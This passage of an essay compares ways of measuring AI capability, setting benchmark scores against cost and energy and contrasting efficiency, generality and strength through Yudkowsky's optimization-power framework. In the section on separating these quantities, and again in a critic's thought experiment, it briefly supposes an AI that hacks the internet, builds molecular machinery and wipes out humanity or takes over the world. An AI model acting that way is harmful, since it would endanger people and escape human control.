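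The November scores, like GPT-6 Astra's, depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which setup counts as the system. Chollet's rule forbids software made for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

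Although the score ignores thinking, the bill doesn't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

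More thinking cost less here because Astra solved the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. In the standard setup, maximum effort scored higher and cost less than the other three levels, so it is the best choice regardless of how many dollars a point is worth. With the adapter, high effort scored 1.3 points more than maximum effort but cost $1,485 more, so the choice between them depends on that value.

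The adapter also saves money because the model keeps its reasoning and doesn't have to redo it. At maximum effort, it cut the bill by a third, but the 55 games still cost $17,332, or about $315 each.

### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures resources physically instead of in dollars. It defines its measure as

intelligence per watt = task accuracy / power used.

The study tests language models that can run on a personal computer, using chips such as Apple's M4 Max, on a sample of real-world queries. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 because both models and chips improved. The study also found that personal computer chips could improve by a further factor of about 1.5 relative to the hardware that large companies use.

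A 5.3-fold rise in intelligence per watt in two years means doubling about every ten months. According to the study, computers' performance per watt doubled every 18 months from 1946 to 2009. That older rate measures only computation per watt, whereas intelligence per watt also rises when a model answers more queries correctly with the same computation.

This is Perrier's Φ turned upside down, with measured accuracy in place of a general measure of intelligence.

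Intelligence per watt divides accuracy by power, so it doesn't account for how long a computer takes to answer. Suppose one computer draws 10 watts and takes 100 seconds to answer a question, while another draws 100 watts and takes 5 seconds. If they are equally accurate, the slow computer scores ten times higher, even though it uses 1,000 joules per answer and the fast one uses 500. Only the energy used matters for an electricity bill, though both power and energy might matter for a computer running on a small battery.

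Like Φ, the ratio can rank a weak system above a strong one, so I trust it more for tracking progress on a fixed set of queries than for choosing a model.

### Why published charts don't divide

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Meta's low-cost model Muse Ember scored 36 on its Intelligence Index. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44, but Ember cost only about a fiftieth as much per task. Dividing score by cost gives

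(36 / 44) × 50 ≈ 41,

so Ember would be about 41 times as intelligent as Wonder. Nobody reads the figures that way. Wonder is the better model at the tasks in the index, and Ember is a bargain.

A customer can run Ember fifty times for the price of running Wonder once, which is an argument for the quotient if Ember sometimes succeeds and someone can check its answers. If Ember has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each independent try, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty tries. But fifty tries are no better than one if Ember can't solve the problem at all, and they may not help much if nobody can tell which answer is right.

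The index also has no natural zero or unit. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's original Muse Spark a score of 52 in April 2026 (*Muse Spark*) and 43 in August 2026 (*Muse Spark 1.2*), and later estimated its score at 31 (*Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). The same model's score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones. If another revision lowered Ember's and Wonder's scores by 20 points each, Ember's advantage would shrink from 41-fold to 33-fold.

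Dividing performance by resources favors weak systems among real models, as it does in theory with blind search. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.51 per puzzle, GPT-5 Mini scored 54.3% at $0.12, and GPT-5 Nano scored 16.5% at $0.03. These results work out to about 129, 450 and 550 points per dollar, which reverses the models' order by score.

A more extreme case is AlexNot, a proof-of-concept puzzle solver without neural networks from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Its score per dollar is more than 14,000 times that of Opus 4.8 at high effort, which solved 72% of the puzzles in a different set. Scores can't go above 100%, but the costs here range from a few thousandths of a cent to thousands of dollars,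 so dividing score by cost mostly ranks systems by how cheap they are.

Journalists and testers treat cost as separate from intelligence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Fable 5 took first place in the Intelligence Index, scoring 5.7% higher than its predecessor at more than double the cost. If intelligence were measured as score divided by cost, the new model would be barely half as intelligent as the old one.

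ARC Prize's chart plots score against cost per task. A line joins each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, and these performance curves usually flatten as thinking time increases. ARC Prize explains the chart by saying that intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". That is very close to Yudkowsky's definition, but the chart shows score and cost separately instead of combining them into a ratio.

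The frontier on such a chart consists of the systems that no other system beats on one measure without losing on the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared models this way in September. Muse Spark 1.3, at its second-highest effort setting, scored 61 for $0.55 a task, and no model that scored 59 or more was cheaper. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 for $0.58, and Claude Opus 5 scored 61 for $1.23. Muse Spark 1.3 is therefore the best buy of the three, however much a buyer values each point.

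Efficiency is also simple to compare when two models have equal scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models scored equally on the Intelligence Index but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. This is Yudkowsky's partial ordering with the axes swapped, since it holds the score equal and compares cost.

A model on the frontier can still cost more than a combination of other models that achieves the same score. Suppose a third model scored 40 at 60% of Wonder's cost, placing it between Ember and Wonder on the frontier. A customer who sent a random half of the tasks to each of Meta's models would also average 40, but at 51% of Wonder's cost.

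### Accuracy, prices and training

None of these scores is in bits of optimization. ARC-AGI grids have ten possible colors per cell, so if every grid is equally likely in the baseline, a correct 3-by-3 output is worth about 30 bits and a correct 10-by-10 output about 332. The percentage score counts them equally. That may be reasonable, because a large grid isn't hard to produce if it is all one color, which was Toby's objection to the alternating bits. But the percentage doesn't measure how rare a good answer is. Nobody has a baseline for the documents and spreadsheets in Artificial Analysis's index, so their bits can't be calculated.

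Prices are a poor substitute for physical costs. A few months after o3's first results, an estimate that used the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, put the smaller run at about $200 a puzzle instead of $27. The computation was the same, but o3 had become about seven times less efficient on paper. (Data Phoenix gives $3,400 a puzzle for the larger run, apparently with a digit missing, since 172 times $200 is $34,400.)

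A company can also change a model's apparent efficiency by changing its prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, Astra would cost half as much per task but use the same amount of energy. A model can't be compared on cost until it has a price. Artificial Analysis left Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort out of its cost comparisons because Meta hadn't announced a price for it.

The published costs cover running a model, not training it. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and the $27 doesn't include that training or any before it. Providers may recover some training costs through their prices, but customers can't tell how much.

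One small project, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, includes training in its cost. Vakde trained a model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using the training puzzles and the test puzzles with their answers hidden. The model scored 44% on the public test set. The 67 cents come to about a sixth of a cent for each of the set's 400 puzzles, excluding Vakde's time and earlier versions of the model.

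All the resources used to train this model can be counted in its efficiency score because it does nothing except ARC puzzles. Training a commercial language model also prepares it to write code and answer millions of people's questions, so attributing all of that training to a few hundred puzzles would be absurd. Any smaller share depends on how much people use the model afterwards, as with the resources used to build the lookup table.

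## Why efficiency, generality and strength are kept apart

A buyer comparing AI models wants to know how well each one performs, how much it costs and how many kinds of work it can handle. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence combines all three, but he also kept a separate term, optimization power, for a system's strength, meaning what it achieves with whatever resources it has. *Optimization* gives a reason to measure strength by itself. If a machine hacks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity, the outcome is the same whether people call the machine intelligent or merely mechanical. A machine that wastes most of its computing power is also still dangerous if it has enough left over.

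### Better designs and bigger budgets

Designers can make a system stronger by giving the same design more hardware, money or time, or by finding a better design. Adding resources may take no new ideas. The argument for separating efficiency from strength is that "intelligence" should name what a better design changes, so an observer has to compare designs that use the same resources.

Yudkowsky's example was a general who wins with fewer troops. An army of 50,000 under a mediocre general may well be stronger than 10,000 soldiers under a brilliant one, so comparing the generals requires imagining them swapping armies. A better design reduces the resources a system needs but never eliminates them. Yudkowsky added that superior technology can win with a handful of troops, but even a suitcase nuclear bomb takes a few kilograms of matter.

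Attributing success to intelligence in this sense rules out other explanations. In an example from *The Futility of Intelligence*, saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or lazy rivals, and saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out overwhelming numbers, luck and better weapons. If "intelligent" only meant "strong", the statement about Lee would rule out none of these. Lee's eventual surrender to an enemy with far more men and factories is not by itself evidence that he was the worse general.

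In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that the world's most powerful politicians would then be its most intelligent people. Patel accepted the point, adding that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. This definition, like Legg and Hutter's, doesn't adjust for resources. Counting the Soviet army and police as Stalin's resources would lower his score, but he wasn't born with them. Control of the Soviet state would count as a resource if the measurement started in 1950, but as a result if it started in 1900.

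Patel also gives an example of talent without power: Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less from clever scheming. A commenter replied that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate on shared goals. If so, it might need less of the authority that people rely on, and extra hardware would increase its strength more directly than extra money increases an inventor's.

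### The man who loses his limbs

Nominull, a reader of *Optimization*, raised the case of a man who loses his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses power but not intelligence. Limbs count as resources because Yudkowsky's list of resources included the means of sensing and moving, as well as time, processors and memory.

Dividing optimization power by resources, however, can count an injury as a gain in intelligence. If a novelist loses both arms and dictates books as good as her old ones, she achieves the same bits of optimization with fewer resources, so her quotient rises. Comparing curves of performance against resources avoids this problem. Her curve for writing novels is the same before and after the accident, and losing her arms only moves her along a flat part of it.

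A curve also has a drawback, because it describes what a system would do with resources it may not have. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and a power supply but no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. Like the computer stranded on the moon, it achieves nothing and can count as intelligent only because of what it would do with more resources. But when a similar question came up about Deep Blue, someone asked how anyone could tell a Deep Blue without outputs from a heavy metal box. Another reader joked that a tree near home was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate. The joke is fair, because claims about what a system would do with more resources need evidence from a time when that system, or one built like it, had them.

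Strength is easier to observe. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described power as what one sees when living among other minds. Their effects on the world are visible even if their methods are not. The commenter used "effort" for the work a search takes, which depends heavily on the method. Someone who only needs to know whether to worry about a rival can measure its strength without working out how it thinks.

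### Poisoned meat and a kicked computer

The case for separating generality from strength comes from contests between unequal opponents. A large asteroid would hit the Earth with enormous force, but with enough warning people could deflect it, perhaps with just a can of black paint, and it wouldn't correct its course. A tiger is harder to deal with because it reacts to what people do, but it can't defend itself against poisoned meat, which is outside anything it evolved to learn about.

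As Yudkowsky put it, one bit is enough to flip a switch that a narrower opponent can't switch back. Kasparov's option of kicking Deep Blue off the table is an example. Suppose Deep Blue's moves put 100 bits of optimization into the position on the board. The kick decides only whether the game continues, so if both possibilities are equally likely in the baseline, stopping the game is worth one bit. Comparing totals would wrongly predict an easy win for Deep Blue, because it can't use any of its 100 bits to stay on the table.

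To predict the outcome of a contest between agents, we need to know which domains each can act in as well as how strong it is. Adding breadth to a total strength score doesn't help, because the sum doesn't show which domains an agent is weak in.

The kick also depends on resources. Kasparov had a foot, while Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces. Tying Kasparov to his chair would have stopped him from kicking the computer without making him any less general. Giving Deep Blue a robot arm wouldn't have protected it, because its program dealt only with the board. The kick therefore takes both a broad enough view of the situation and some means of acting on it. Poisoning a tiger likewise takes meat, poison and time, and Yudkowsky granted that a person thrown naked into a pit with a tiger, with no chance to prepare, may be in trouble.

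During the 2008 financial crisis, a reader objected that people have weaknesses like the tiger's, and suggested that opaque mortgage-backed securities were the human equivalent of poisoned meat. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought selling someone a bad security was more like trying to outrun the tiger or punch it on the nose, because the victim can understand what is happening and fight back, if it occurs to them. This difference is real but hard to observe, because a bank that fails to understand a security loses its money whether it was incapable of understanding or just didn't try.

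In a later discussion, one participant suggested putting two agents with incompatible goals into the same world and calling the one that gets its way the stronger. This might make a separate measure of breadth unnecessary, because nobody can program every response in advance if the world is complicated enough, so a strong agent would also have to be general. Another participant pointed out that such contests may not give each agent a single score. Agent A might reliably beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as can happen among predators. Each would have a weakness that only one rival could exploit, and an observer would have to describe those weaknesses to predict who wins.

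### The supercomputer and the phone

Defining "intelligence" as efficiency conflicts with ordinary usage. A commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level and a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer smarter. The commenter compared this with engines, whose efficiency and power are different quantities, and argued that "intelligence" in everyday English refers to power.

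Another critic asked what happens if someone repeatedly doubles an AI's optimization power by tripling its resources. After ten rounds the AI is 1,024 times as strong and uses 59,049 times the resources, so its quotient has dropped to less than 2% of the original. It might be able to take over the world, yet by this measure it would be far less intelligent than when it started. The critic also wondered whether ants would turn out to be more intelligent than mice, which have much larger brains.

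A defender of the quotient replied that any sensible agent should get at least three times as much done with three times the resources, because it can do three jobs at once. This works for separate jobs, such as opening three locks, but often fails for a single job. Blind search, for example, gains only about 1.6 bits of optimization power from tripling the number of options it samples, however many bits it already has.

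Like Legg and Hutter's example of the rat, these cases count against dividing by resources more than against comparing at equal resources. If the phone's program reached a fifth-grade level when run on the supercomputer, most people would probably agree that it was the better program. If it stayed at a second-grade level on any hardware, calling it the more intelligent of the two would sound perverse. So ordinary speakers do recognize good design, even if they use "smart" for strength. Their usage counts against Yudkowsky's choice of which quantity to call intelligence. But he was proposing what the word should mean, and someone who rejects the proposal still needs two words to describe the phone and the supercomputer.

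### Whether efficiency needs its own measure

Some critics thought a good measure of strength already covers efficiency. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that Yudkowsky's bits implicitly account for resources such as processor cycles and memory, because an agent that thinks too slowly gets little done and so scores low. The opposing view was that the formula only ranks outcomes and leaves out the resources needed to reach them.

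Whether a strength score reflects efficiency depends on the task. When a task has a deadline, a system that is too slow, as a giant lookup table on ordinary hardware would be, fails and earns no bits of optimization power. But meeting a deadline doesn't show whether a system is fast because of its program or its hardware. If one route planner answers within a second on a phone and another needs a warehouse of processors to give the same answer in the same time, both get full marks. Including the cost of electricity in the goal would distinguish them, but their scores would then depend on its price. That suits someone deciding which planner to run, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the performance comes from the program or the hardware, since a change in price would alter the scores even if the programs stayed the same.

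Thrift can help a machine achieve its final goal, although a reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* objected that it has no value for such a goal. If a machine's only goal is to cure one disease, leftover money is worthless to it once it has succeeded. Until then, it still has reason to be careful, because a method that needs more money than is available will fail. An observer can also call the method wasteful without assuming that saving money is one of the machine's goals, just as engineers can measure the fuel consumption of a car whose owner gets free gas.

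### When performance curves cross

Comparing designs at equal resources gives a clear answer only if the same design is ahead at every resource level. Suppose design A reaches 20 bits with 1 unit of resources and gains nothing from more. Design B reaches 5 bits with 1 unit and 60 bits with 1,000, gaining the same number of bits with each tenfold increase.

| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20 bits | 5 bits |
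| 10 units | 20 bits | 23 bits |
| 100 units | 20 bits | 42 bits |
| 1,000 units | 20 bits | 60 bits |

The curves cross at about 6.6 units. No single number can express this, and the obvious measures rank the two designs differently. A is better on bits per unit, with 20 at its best, while B never gets more than about 5.5. B's highest score is three times A's. B is also better on bits beyond blind search, at least if each unit tests one candidate. B's best result is then 50, with its largest budget, and A's is 20, with its smallest.

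Someone with 1,000 units also has to decide how to divide them. If they spend one unit on each of 1,000 separate problems, A gets 20,000 bits and B gets 5,000. If they spend all 1,000 units on one hard problem, B gets 60 bits and A gets 20.

MIRI's rule is to favor the more frugal of two equally capable agents, so A is the more intelligent design at 20 bits, where B needs 6.6 times as many resources. But this comparison uses only one point from each curve and leaves out B's ability to reach 60 bits. A system containing both designs could use A for small budgets and B for large ones. It would do at least as well as either at every budget, so even the partial ordering would rank it above both.

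Real designs differ in how much they gain from extra resources. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the LSTM, a leading design until about 2017, and the transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match the transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. The researchers estimate that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of computation in use in 2017. They caution that better tuning might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs.

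If a better design always worked like a fixed multiple of extra hardware, that multiple would be a good measure of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this when they compared modern transformers with an early version, because the advantage hardly changed with scale. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs did depend on scale, so it can't be stated without saying how much hardware is used. Although design and resources are different things, it isn't always possible to say how much each contributes to strength, which complicates the argument for separating efficiency from strength.

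Measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with a refinement called mixture of experts, each using more computation than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so growth against that baseline is zero. The 63% could be mistaken for rapid progress in design, although only the amount of computation changed.

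### A score at a stated budget, or a profile

The simplest remedy is to fix a resource budget and compare scores at that budget. This works well for contests and for buyers who know what they can spend. But the choice of budget may decide the winner, as it does here, where A wins at 1 unit and B wins at 100.

Averaging over several budgets still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. If some jobs have a budget of 1 unit and the rest have 1,000, B has the higher average when more than 3 in 11 jobs have the large budget. A hospital with a few hard cases and a phone company with millions of easy ones could both calculate the average correctly and still buy different systems.

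The alternative is to publish a profile that lists a system's strength, performance curve and breadth separately. Goertzel set a precedent by defining a measure of the degree of generality alongside his measures of pragmatic general intelligence and its efficient version. A profile would replace the efficient version with a curve, since a quotient can't show where the performance curves of two designs cross.

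Suppose A currently runs on 1,000 units of resources and B on 1. A's profile would list a strength of 20 bits, a flat curve and good results in 3 domains out of 50, while B's would list a strength of 5 bits, a rising curve and good results in 30 domains. A rival worried about the next hour should pay more attention to A in the few domains it handles. An investor with spare hardware should prefer B, and a rival should worry about that investor. If these people saw only one of the three entries, whichever it was, some of them would misjudge the systems.

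Efficiency, generality and strength are not independent. A system's strength in a domain is its optimization power at the resources it actually has, which is one point on the curve of power against resources for that domain. Generality also has to be measured at a stated budget, because a system may do well in 5 domains with 1 unit of resources and in 40 with 1,000. A full profile of a system in 50 domains at 4 budgets takes 200 measurements, and many pairs of systems would still have no overall ranking.

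Tests at large budgets are the most expensive and can be the most revealing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a major improvement may look modest at a small scale, and that some designs might do worse at that scale but better at a large one. They did not observe such a reversal in their own experiments, where the LSTM was behind at both levels of performance. If such designs exist, a laboratory that tests new ideas only on small models will discard some of the best ones.
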